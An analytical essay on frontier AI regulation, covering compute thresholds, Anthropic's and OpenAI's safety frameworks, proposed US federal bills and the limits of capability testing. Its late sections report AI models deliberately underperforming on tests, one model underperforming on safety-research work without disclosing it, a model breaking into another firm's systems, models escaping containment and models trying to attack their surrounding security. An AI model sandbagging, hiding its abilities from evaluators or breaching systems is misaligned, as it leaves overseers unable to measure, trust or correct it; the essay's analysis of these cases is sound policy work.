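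Meanwhile, ordinary models cross the thresholds as developers train with more compute. The world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Individual training runs need not grow as fast, since companies also use their chips to serve customers and run experiments. But if a developer's typical run grew 2.5-fold a year, the successor to a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP now would reach 10²⁶ in about two and a half years, even if much better models already existed by then.

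### Should the line go up or down?

Recital 111 says the Commission should adjust the threshold for "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", without distinguishing between their effects. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let smaller runs produce a given ability, while cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it, because more and more unremarkable models will exceed it.

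Suppose a dangerous ability first appears this year in a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. If training efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, producing that ability will take only about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three years, and a threshold meant to catch it would have to fall to that level. A threshold meant to catch the most advanced models would have to rise instead. The compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year up to 2024. At fourfold growth, a threshold starting at 10²⁶ FLOP would reach 6.4 × 10²⁷ in three years, about a thousand times higher than the threshold for the dangerous ability.

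Whether a higher or lower threshold is better depends on the law's purpose. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That standard rises as models improve, which favours a higher threshold. California's law addresses catastrophic risk, and a model that can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become safer because a better model exists. This favours a lower threshold, unless defences have improved in the meantime. France and Germany's request is easier to justify under the EU's definition than under California's aim, although their stated motive was to help local firms.

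No single compute threshold can both keep up with the frontier and cover older abilities for long. Legislators could index the threshold to the largest known training run, but older abilities would then steadily fall outside oversight as they became cheaper to reproduce.

### Longer thinking and distilled copies

Developers can also improve what a model does after training it. Many recent models work through a problem in a long chain of written steps before answering, which uses compute each time someone asks a question. In the mid-2025 essay *A Moving Target*, Leicht argues that this shift made thresholds based on pre-training compute confusing soon after the EU added one to the AI Act. Leicht thinks the leading models would also have been hard to classify under SB 1047.

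The objection is only partly right about the EU, which counts fine-tuning and other training before release. The EU does not count the compute that a finished model uses to answer questions, but including it would hardly help. A model with 100 billion parameters uses roughly 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so even writing 50 million tokens to solve one hard problem would take only about 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of the American threshold. Letting a model work for days instead of seconds could therefore greatly change what it can do without noticeably changing any total a regulator might calculate.

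Distillation creates a larger gap. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher" and gets much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. Suppose a 200-billion-parameter teacher generates 5 trillion tokens, which takes 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Training a 20-billion-parameter student on those tokens takes another 6 × 10²³. The EU's broad definition counts both steps, but the total is about a quarter of its threshold.

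New York's law covers distilled models, which are trained on another model's outputs, based on their origin instead of their size. California's law doesn't address distillation, as Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note. New York's approach seems better because it tracks capabilities as they pass from one model to another, but applying it requires knowing where a distilled model's training data came from. A developer that collected the outputs of a rival's model through an ordinary customer account would have good reason not to disclose it.

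### How far does a first filter excuse the misses?

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn argue that compute thresholds will always cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. They quote the industry group Chamber of Progress, which called California's threshold "an arbitrary proxy for capability and risk". They also worry that developers will stop training just below a threshold and release more error-prone models as a result. Mid-sized companies could do this, but a leading developer would fall behind its rivals if it gave up a large part of its training to avoid publishing a safety framework.

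The same two lawyers accept that the law needs a clear line, because a list of qualitative factors would leave companies guessing. They disagree with defenders of compute about which quantity should set that line, not about whether to have one. Each alternative to compute has a weakness. Revenue and user numbers measure how far a product has spread, not what it can do, and Leicht points out that developers can train a model to do well on a test or to fail it on purpose.

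Defenders reply that compute is meant as a filter, not a measure of danger. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* says the filter triggers closer scrutiny, such as testing, and needs a mechanism for updates. The institute LawAI told a Californian working group that compute thresholds are preferable for now to thresholds based on the developer, but called updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy". Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and called its 10²⁶ threshold an acceptable starting point, but warned that some powerful models might fall below it.

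The filter argument is a good answer to complaints that the thresholds catch harmless models. If 100 models pass the line and only 5 are dangerous, the providers of the other 95 have to do some paperwork and testing, and in the EU they can ask for an exemption. But if another 3 dangerous models are below the line, scrutinizing the models above it will not find them. The argument is therefore weakest on distillation and algorithmic progress, which both let dangerous models stay below the line.

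The EU has a partial remedy, because the Commission can designate models that fall below the compute threshold. Its scientific panel, appointed in June 2026, can alert it to such models. The Commission's early enforcement has also looked well beyond compute, asking OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models escaped containment. The panel contributed questions. Those companies' models would be above any threshold the Commission is likely to choose, so these cases do not show whether it would notice a small, distilled model in time.

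For models near a compute threshold, whether the law covers them also depends on figures that developers supply. An open letter to EU leaders in November asked the EU to build the capacity to check companies' declarations, including those on compute (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) makes the simpler request that companies publish the training compute of each model, which they already know.

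## Do AI developers keep to the thresholds they set themselves?

AI companies also set thresholds for themselves, in safety policies that no outside body has to approve. So far, the leading developers have mostly kept the promises they could meet alone without too great a sacrifice, but they have rewritten or loosely interpreted the ones that would have required them to stop. Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

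An AI developer that sets thresholds in its own policy commits to them before it has a new model ready and a rival about to release one. But it has given no one else the power to hold it to that commitment. The developer writes the policy, runs the tests, decides what the results mean and can amend the text at any time.

### What the if-then promises required

The policies consist of *if-then commitments*. If a model reaches a capability threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place or pause. For example, if tests showed that a model could substantially help a biology student make a known pathogen, the company would need filters that block such requests and enough security to stop criminals from stealing the model. Until both worked, it could not release the model or, under the strictest commitments, keep training it.

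Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The company defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, intending to fill them in as models improved. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes the 2023 promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever Anthropic could not meet the required level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe without adequate safeguards.

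The policy also had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly malicious developer racing towards a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the clause, allowing itself to lower its safeguards if any other developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

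The policy did change what Anthropic built. To meet the ASL-3 standard, the company developed classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) reports that it activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and has worked to improve them since. It has also promised to keep them whatever its rivals do. But in May 2025 it also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

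### Anthropic drops the pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. The table shows the main changes.

| Situation | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards are not ready | Pause training or release | No commitment to pause |
| Rivals lack similar safeguards | Start from strong safeguards; may lower them | Start from weaker ones; strengthen them if rivals do or if Anthropic has a clear lead |
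| States might steal a model | Stronger security required at a later threshold | Stronger security recommended for the whole industry |
| A model could do an entry-level researcher's job | Explain in writing how the risks are acceptable | No threshold; the next one is a doubling of the pace of AI progress |
| A model could help make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards |

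Instead of the pause, Anthropic promised more disclosure. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the danger from its models and explains why it decided to proceed. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals it sets itself, which it calls public but nonbinding. By its own assessment, it has met some of them early. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October it finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, almost three months ahead of schedule.

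Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times, most recently in July with version 3.4 (2026). One revision clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Another let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors, request outside reviews of Risk Reports.

### Would stopping alone reduce the risk?

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that pausing alone might not make anyone safer. A less careful company could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose much of its ability to do safety research. In a hypothetical example, the chance of a catastrophe is 2 percent if Anthropic leads with incomplete safeguards and 3 percent if a less careful rival leads. Losing the lead by pausing alone would then raise the risk by half.

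But a pause would also warn the public, and it might persuade governments to require safeguards from every developer. If the probability of that were p, and the safeguards cut the risk to 1 percent, the expected risk after a pause would be 3 − 2p percent, so pausing would be better if p were above one half. Williams and Freund think a pause could have prompted such requirements. Anthropic is more pessimistic, because governments have moved slowly and its own test results have been too ambiguous to support a strong case. Its argument also depends on believing that it is more careful than its rivals, and any developer can believe that about itself.

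Anthropic also argues that the consequences of crossing a threshold discouraged it from declaring one crossed. The people interpreting the tests had a reason to avoid a finding that could force the company to buy very expensive safeguards or stop work. American food regulators had a similar reason not to find that nitrite caused cancer.

The threshold for an entry-level researcher's job shows how much room there was for interpretation. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold. Anthropic had also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, much as it would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold, which makes the removal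 look less bad than it otherwise would.

### Was it ever a promise?

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, thinks Anthropic was right to admit that it would not keep its commitments. He also thinks it broke promises that people had relied on, and that some had based their decision about whether to support the company partly on those promises. He expects the reversal to make later agreements harder, among AI companies and between companies and governments.

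Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, told Mowshowitz's readers that he considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic should never have published it. But he recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that it "binds them to a mast". In 2023 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, rebuked a critic for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear. Hubinger has since argued that he meant the policy stated its conditions clearly, not that they would never change.

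Anthropic's policy always allowed for revision and contained an escape clause. But Williams and Freund observe that many people believed the pause was binding, and that Anthropic did not correct them. The company therefore got some of the benefits of a binding rule, including the trust of potential employees, while keeping the freedom to change its mind.

Williams and Freund first reacted badly to version 3.0 and then warmed to it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, so they thought the loss was smaller than it appeared. Under the old text, the company would have had to either fall behind or invoke the escape clause and argue that its own models added little risk, even if they added a lot. They prefer an open retreat with more disclosure. But they worry that other companies will copy the retreat without the disclosure, and they think Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation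 if it believes competition is the problem.

Mowshowitz promised to say publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants the industry to slow down. Anthropic made the delay at its own discretion, nine months after dropping its commitment to pause. The delay is too short to show what the company would do if safeguards took a year to build. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026),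 so the delay may not have been very costly either.

### OpenAI's first "Critical" model

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, because it could do serious harm even if it is never released. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction.

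At this level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI added that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached this level.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in an unreleased model called Astra. It introduced stricter security controls and paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet them (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). By then, OpenAI was also dealing with an accident in which, during a test, another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

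After the accident, OpenAI stopped one stage of training on its newest models for two weeks. It held back its largest planned training run for longer, restarting it on 28 August. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes how the company rated Astra "Critical" on 1 September, judged its safeguards sufficient, and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. The release came less than four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI has since given the same rating to a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and test results that the UK AI Security Institute published in December support the rating for both models.

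On a strict reading, OpenAI did not follow its framework in August. The framework contained no Critical standard, so all development of Astra should have stopped until the company wrote one. On a more generous reading, the controls OpenAI announced on 7 August were that standard, and the company halted everything that fell short of them. Even on that reading, OpenAI was writing the standard when it already had to meet it. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI was still only promising to revise the framework.

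The slowdown was real, however. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored, and it initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a test that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own figures. The company's leaders decide whether such results are good enough, with advice from an internal safety group.

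It is hard to tell how much the threshold contributed to the slowdown. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the accident and the evidence about Astra, and the two-week training pause began in response to the accident. A company with no framework might also have paused after breaking into another firm's systems.

### If a rival goes first

OpenAI's framework also has a competitor clause. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, but only if it:

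- has rigorously confirmed what the rival did
- judges that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk
- announces the change publicly
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's

Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were divided over the revision that introduced these terms. OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk.

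These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's old clause, which applied even when a rival was only about to cross a threshold. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them, with no outside check. The last condition is also weak, because if every developer adopted it, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful company in the industry. OpenAI justified releasing Astra by arguing that the model's safeguards were sufficient, not by relying on the clause.

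Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, has the same if-then form, with thresholds called critical capability levels. Its competitor provision was the broadest of the three. The February 2025 version presented the company's safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that the company might adopt them only if others did. Anthropic adopted a similar position a year later and attracted far more criticism, probably because it had originally promised more.

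### Enforcement, competition or vagueness?

Asking what an outside enforcer with power over a single company could have fixed helps separate the causes of these failures. Such an enforcer could have held OpenAI to its plan to update the framework before a model reached the Critical level. Competition did not make that impossible, since the company had more than a year to write the missing standard. In a smaller example, Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had completed a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. The lapse was harmless, and the company argued that rushed tests would be worse, but a regulated company such as a bank cannot double its own deadline after missing it.

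The same enforcer could not have solved the problem behind Anthropic's dropped pause. Forcing only Anthropic to stop would have left it pausing alone, which the company considers dangerous, so a remedy would have to cover its rivals too. Some of the safeguards also could not yet be achieved. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND, which judged that security able to withstand the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. In Halac and Yared's theory, when penalties are weak, the limit should be loosened so that the government will respect it, and Anthropic defends version 3.0 on similar grounds.

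Competition still leaves some room to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed Astra in August, while Anthropic maintained that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed its planned safeguards. Anthropic then delayed in November. Neither company waited for the other to agree, but both delays were short, and an open-ended pause would be a much harder test.

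Vague thresholds are a separate problem, because even a powerful enforcer would have struggled to tell whether a model had crossed them. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high. The company supported a laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The safeguards can be as vague as the thresholds. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" against misuse.

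Both companies have sometimes chosen caution when they were unsure. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards without being sure they were required, and OpenAI tightened its controls before it had confirmed that Astra was Critical. Caution is easier when the safeguards are manageable. Anthropic changed its policy when caution would have meant a long halt or security that nobody knows how to build.

California's SB 53 now provides some outside enforcement by letting the state seek up to $1 million for each violation when a large developer fails to follow its own published safety framework. This duty begins at $500 million in yearly revenue, of which $1 million is 0.2 percent. A developer can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance framework to meet its legal obligations, so breaking a promise in its Responsible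 Scaling Policy would not necessarily expose it to a fine.

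## Which AI safety decisions can be fixed in advance?

California's SB 53 mostly holds developers to promises they wrote themselves. Several members of the US Congress want federal law to settle more of these decisions, or to give them to officials, auditors or courts. None of their proposals has passed. Most would let the government block a dangerous model, but they differ on who has to act first and what that party has to prove.

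### Five proposals for a federal law

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, seven weeks after publishing a discussion draft (*Congress moves at tech pace*). The July text covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold three states already use (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed auditor to report at least every six months on whether their safeguards were adequate.

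Under the bill, the secretary of commerce could suspend a model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines such a risk as a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed kind, such as an unsupervised cyberattack. According to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and renewing a final order would require a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order.

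Trahan has since revised the bill so that it no longer overrides stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revision with two newer proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, and would require models to meet standards set by the government.

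The SAFE draft is also the first to address the speed of progress. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could also require human oversight of AI research, which would in effect ban research done entirely by AI.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September to ban artificial superintelligence, as Irwin (2026) reports in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*. The bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits. Reason magazine argued in November that this would criminalize AI already in use.

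The last proposal, a draft bill circulated by the developer Anthropic, uses the same casualty and damage figures as FRONTIER but counts only harm caused by biological weapons, cyberattacks or models that evade their developer's controls. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that outside evaluators, whom the developers may pay, would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. To block the model, the department would have to persuade a federal court.

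| Proposal | Fixed in the text | Left to judgment | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Compute and spending lines; casualty and damage figures; length of emergency orders | Whether safeguards are adequate and a risk is imminent | The developer can release the model |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Whether to approve | The model stays unreleased |
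| SAFE AI Act draft | Testing before use; a duty to meet federal standards | The standards, any limit on growth, and emergency halts | There are no standards to meet |
| Superintelligence ban | The ban and a list of precursor traits | Whether a system has those traits | The ban still applies |
| Anthropic's draft | Casualty and damage figures; three causes | Whether a court finds the risk imminent | The developer can release the model |

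The last column matters most for a rule that has to withstand pressure. Under MONITOR, an official cannot avoid a fight with a developer by waiting, because waiting keeps the model off the market. Under the July version of FRONTIER, waiting lets the release go ahead, much as regulators' delays let insolvent thrifts stay open.

### Fifty casualties, but how likely?

Applying the casualty and damage figures in FRONTIER and Anthropic's draft requires judgment, even though they look like binding rules, because nobody can count the victims of an attack that hasn't happened. Suppose a model creates a 5 percent chance of an attack that would injure or kill 2,000 people. The expected toll is 100, twice the figure in the bills, but the most likely toll is zero. FRONTIER requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material" but doesn't give a minimum probability, so one secretary could suspend this model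 and another could leave it alone.

FRONTIER's test for adequate safeguards leaves even more room for judgment. Auditors would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its expected catastrophic harm. A model worth $20 billion to the economy would pass despite a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, because the expected damage is $10 billion. Many people would refuse that bargain, especially if they bore the risk and others got the benefits.

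The figures determine who has to make an argument, and Anthropic's draft puts nearly all of that burden on the government. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the court would owe no deference to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking a model harms the developer, users and the public, but the draft does not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim also objects that the department could never set standards for evaluators or for safe models, while the draft would override many state laws, so only Congress could fix a mistake.

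Anthropic has some reason to want a court involved. According to the Office of Congressman Lieu, the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down two of the company's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. An official with an unchecked power to halt models could use it to punish a company for its politics. But FRONTIER also gives developers a hearing and an appeal. The main difference is that a FRONTIER order can keep the model suspended during the dispute, while Anthropic's draft keeps it available until the government wins. When the feared harm is a biological weapon, it seems better to suspend the model first and argue afterwards.

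After the draft leaked, Anthropic said it would revise the language on state laws, which its head of federal affairs called "not precise enough". Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than FRONTIER's on security and on models that escape containment.

### Principles first, rules later

The SAFE draft is close to an approach that *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024) recommends. The paper contrasts principles, such as requiring AI systems to be safe and secure, with rules, such as requiring tests for dangerous abilities by a specified protocol. The trade-off is similar to the one Kaplow described between standards and rules, though rules can also encourage box-ticking.

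Schuett and colleagues would begin with principles, have regulators watch closely how developers apply them, and add rules as knowledge grows. Their case assumes that the risks are poorly understood and changing, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices. The third assumption is the most doubtful. Developers know their models best, but a regulator that learns what is safe mainly from the companies it regulates is in the same position as Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima.

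Their plan also needs a regulator with enough skilled staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, made this point about a similar proposal from OpenAI, writing that a requirement to test models before release has force only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". It added that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a market of private assessors.

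A principle also doesn't require officials to replace it with a rule later. American agencies have often promised to revisit their rules but seldom done so. The July version of FRONTIER handles this sensibly by giving officials 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' safety policies and making them review those requirements every year.

### How much risk is too much?

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, also from 2024, Leonie Koessler and two co-authors suggest setting a *risk threshold*, which is a maximum probability of a stated harm. Risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, because a capability matters only for the harm it could lead to, but risk is much harder to measure. Koessler and her co-authors therefore recommend using risk thresholds to choose capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

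Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 groups try to make a biological weapon each year and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The yearly chance of an attack is then about 1 in 2,000. If the government will accept an increase of at most 1 in 1,000 in that chance, a model may at most triple each group's chance of success. Testers can then check whether a model reaches that limit, perhaps by comparing how far volunteers get with and without its help.

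If 500 groups are trying instead of 50, however, a model that only doubles their chances raises the yearly risk by 1 in 200, five times the permitted increase. Nobody knows the number of such groups to within a factor of ten. The calculation is still useful because it separates how much risk the public should accept from how much risk a model adds, two questions that people usually argue about at once. Legislators are the right people to decide how much risk is acceptable, and Koessler and colleagues similarly think that regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds. But legislators have no special skill at estimating how much risk a model adds.

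### The case for waiting

If the inputs are this uncertain, Congress might do better to wait. Early numbers tend to remain in use, as the Biden administration's temporary 10²⁶ figure did. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argues in a statement collected by Capitol Releases that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work". He supports FRONTIER because it relies on competing verifiers instead. LawAI's Charlie Bullock is more worried than Freedman about such competition. Commenting on Anthropic's draft, which would let evaluators certify themselves, he predicts that auditors will compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

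A weak federal law could also displace better ones. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called FRONTIER's predecessor the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it worse than nothing as written, because it would have overridden so many state laws.

But delaying a law also has drawbacks. The philosopher David Collingridge observed in 1980 that a technology is easiest to change when people know least about its effects, and hardest to change once they depend on it. Officials who face an emergency without a suitable law will also use an unsuitable one, as the Commerce Department apparently did with its export powers. And waiting gives people time to learn only if something slows the technology down in the meantime. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) models a technology whose dangers society discovers gradually, and finds that the best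 course is to adopt it gradually, which is an argument for delaying the technology's use rather than the law.

The SAFE draft's emergency powers would take effect almost at once, but most of its other measures would not start for 18 months.

Congress can make some decisions now with little loss. Even without knowing which abilities will turn out to be dangerous, it can decide who may order a model halted, how long the order lasts, who pays the evaluators and what happens if an official misses a deadline. These decisions depend on people's incentives, which are much better understood than AI. A numerical limit on capability is harder to set in advance because it depends on knowing which abilities are dangerous.

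### A limit on how well models predict text

Any limit on the growth of capabilities needs a way to measure them. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested using *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

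A language model gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the correct tokens in a passage probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives one correct token a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

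The measure has advantages over a compute threshold. It reflects better algorithms as well as larger training runs, so a developer could not get under the limit just by training more efficiently. It also takes little computation, and it changes smoothly, which would give some warning that a limit was near.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and developers reward its successes. This can make it far better at breaking into computers, for example, without making it better at predicting text. A company at its perplexity limit could therefore keep making its models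 more capable through reinforcement learning.

Some forms of gaming are easy to prevent. Suppose a model's total uncertainty over a 1,000-character passage is 750 bits. If its developer splits the passage into 250 tokens, the model averages 3 bits per token, or a perplexity of 8. Splitting it into 375 tokens lowers the average to 2 bits, or a perplexity of 4, even though the model predicts the passage equally well. Measuring bits per character removes the difference, since the result is 0.75 either way. It is harder to stop a developer from making a model look weaker than it is by training it less on the kind of text the test uses. Secret test passages would help a little, but developers could probably guess what kind of text they contained.

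Kaplan's objection about reinforcement learning seems decisive against a fixed limit on perplexity. The Federal Reserve's money targets failed in much the same way. Perplexity could still be useful as an early signal that a developer's base models have improved sharply and need a closer look.

### When a model recognizes the test

Testing a model's abilities directly avoids the problem of relying on a proxy, but it works only if the model tries its best. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (December 2024), Apollo Research reported an early case in which a model did not. While taking an arithmetic test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came across a document stating that developers would remove the arithmetic skills of models that scored above 50 percent. Its accuracy fell from 99 percent to 34 percent, below the score that would have triggered the removal.

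Newer models are much more likely to suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model can suspect a test without deliberately failing it, and these tests did not measure dangerous skills. But OpenAI found in November that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 percent of graded items when researchers described coding work as safety research, compared with 16 percent when they described matching work as capabilities research. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse on the work described as safety research, and OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect it.

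A model that designs a working cyberattack during a test has that skill, but a model that fails may have it too, because the testers may not have drawn it out. A high score is therefore a good reason to add safeguards, but a low score is a poor reason to remove them.

Outsiders who can only send a model questions have few ways to tell these explanations apart. With the right access, assessors inside the company could briefly train a copy of the model on the task to see if a hidden skill appears, compare test results with the model's ordinary work, and ask the engineers what surprised them. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called independent monitors within AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard.

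Anthropic and OpenAI have started to arrange outside review. In October, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to its employees', and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organizations, each with a defined scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

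Bank supervision suggests that embedded assessors can improve the information behind a decision, but that someone with authority must be obliged to act on it. Strict examiners got failing banks closed sooner, but the examiners at Silicon Valley Bank knew its weaknesses and still acted too slowly. Assessors who work among a company's staff every day may also come to share its outlook, which is a reason to rotate them.

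### Forty models, four of them dangerous

A rule with five parts could use an imperfect test without depending on it entirely:

- A *compute filter* selects models for testing.
- A *capability test* flags those with dangerous skills.
- A *minimum response* applies to every flagged model. Suppose that for 60 days the developer may give access only to approved users, while assessors investigate.
- A *verified exception* lets a developer out of that response early if an independent checker finds the model safe.
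- A *dated review* makes officials re-examine the numbers in public.

Suppose the compute filter selects 40 models a year for testing, of which 4 are dangerous. The test misses a quarter of the dangerous models and wrongly flags a tenth of the harmless ones. It therefore catches 3 dangerous models and raises 3.6 false alarms, so nearly half of the flagged models are dangerous. A small distilled model below the compute threshold would never be tested, so officials would also need the power to select such models for testing.

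The response should be proportionate to the signal's reliability. If 60 days of restricted access costs a developer $100 million, restricting the 6.6 models flagged each year costs $660 million. That is $220 million for each dangerous model restrained, which would be worthwhile if each restraint prevented an average of $250 million in damage. A permanent ban costing $2 billion a model would cost $4.4 billion for each dangerous model and be far harder to defend.

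The exception involves a similar trade-off. Suppose the checker clears 90 percent of the false alarms but also mistakenly clears 10 percent of the dangerous models. This saves developers about $354 million and releases an average of 0.3 dangerous models a year. It is worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model early causes less than about $1.2 billion in harm on average. For a more cautious checker, who clears half of the false alarms and only 1 percent of the dangerous models, that limit rises to about $6.1 billion. The checker should be more reluctant to clear models when the possible harm is greater, and developers should not be able to shop around for a more lenient checker.

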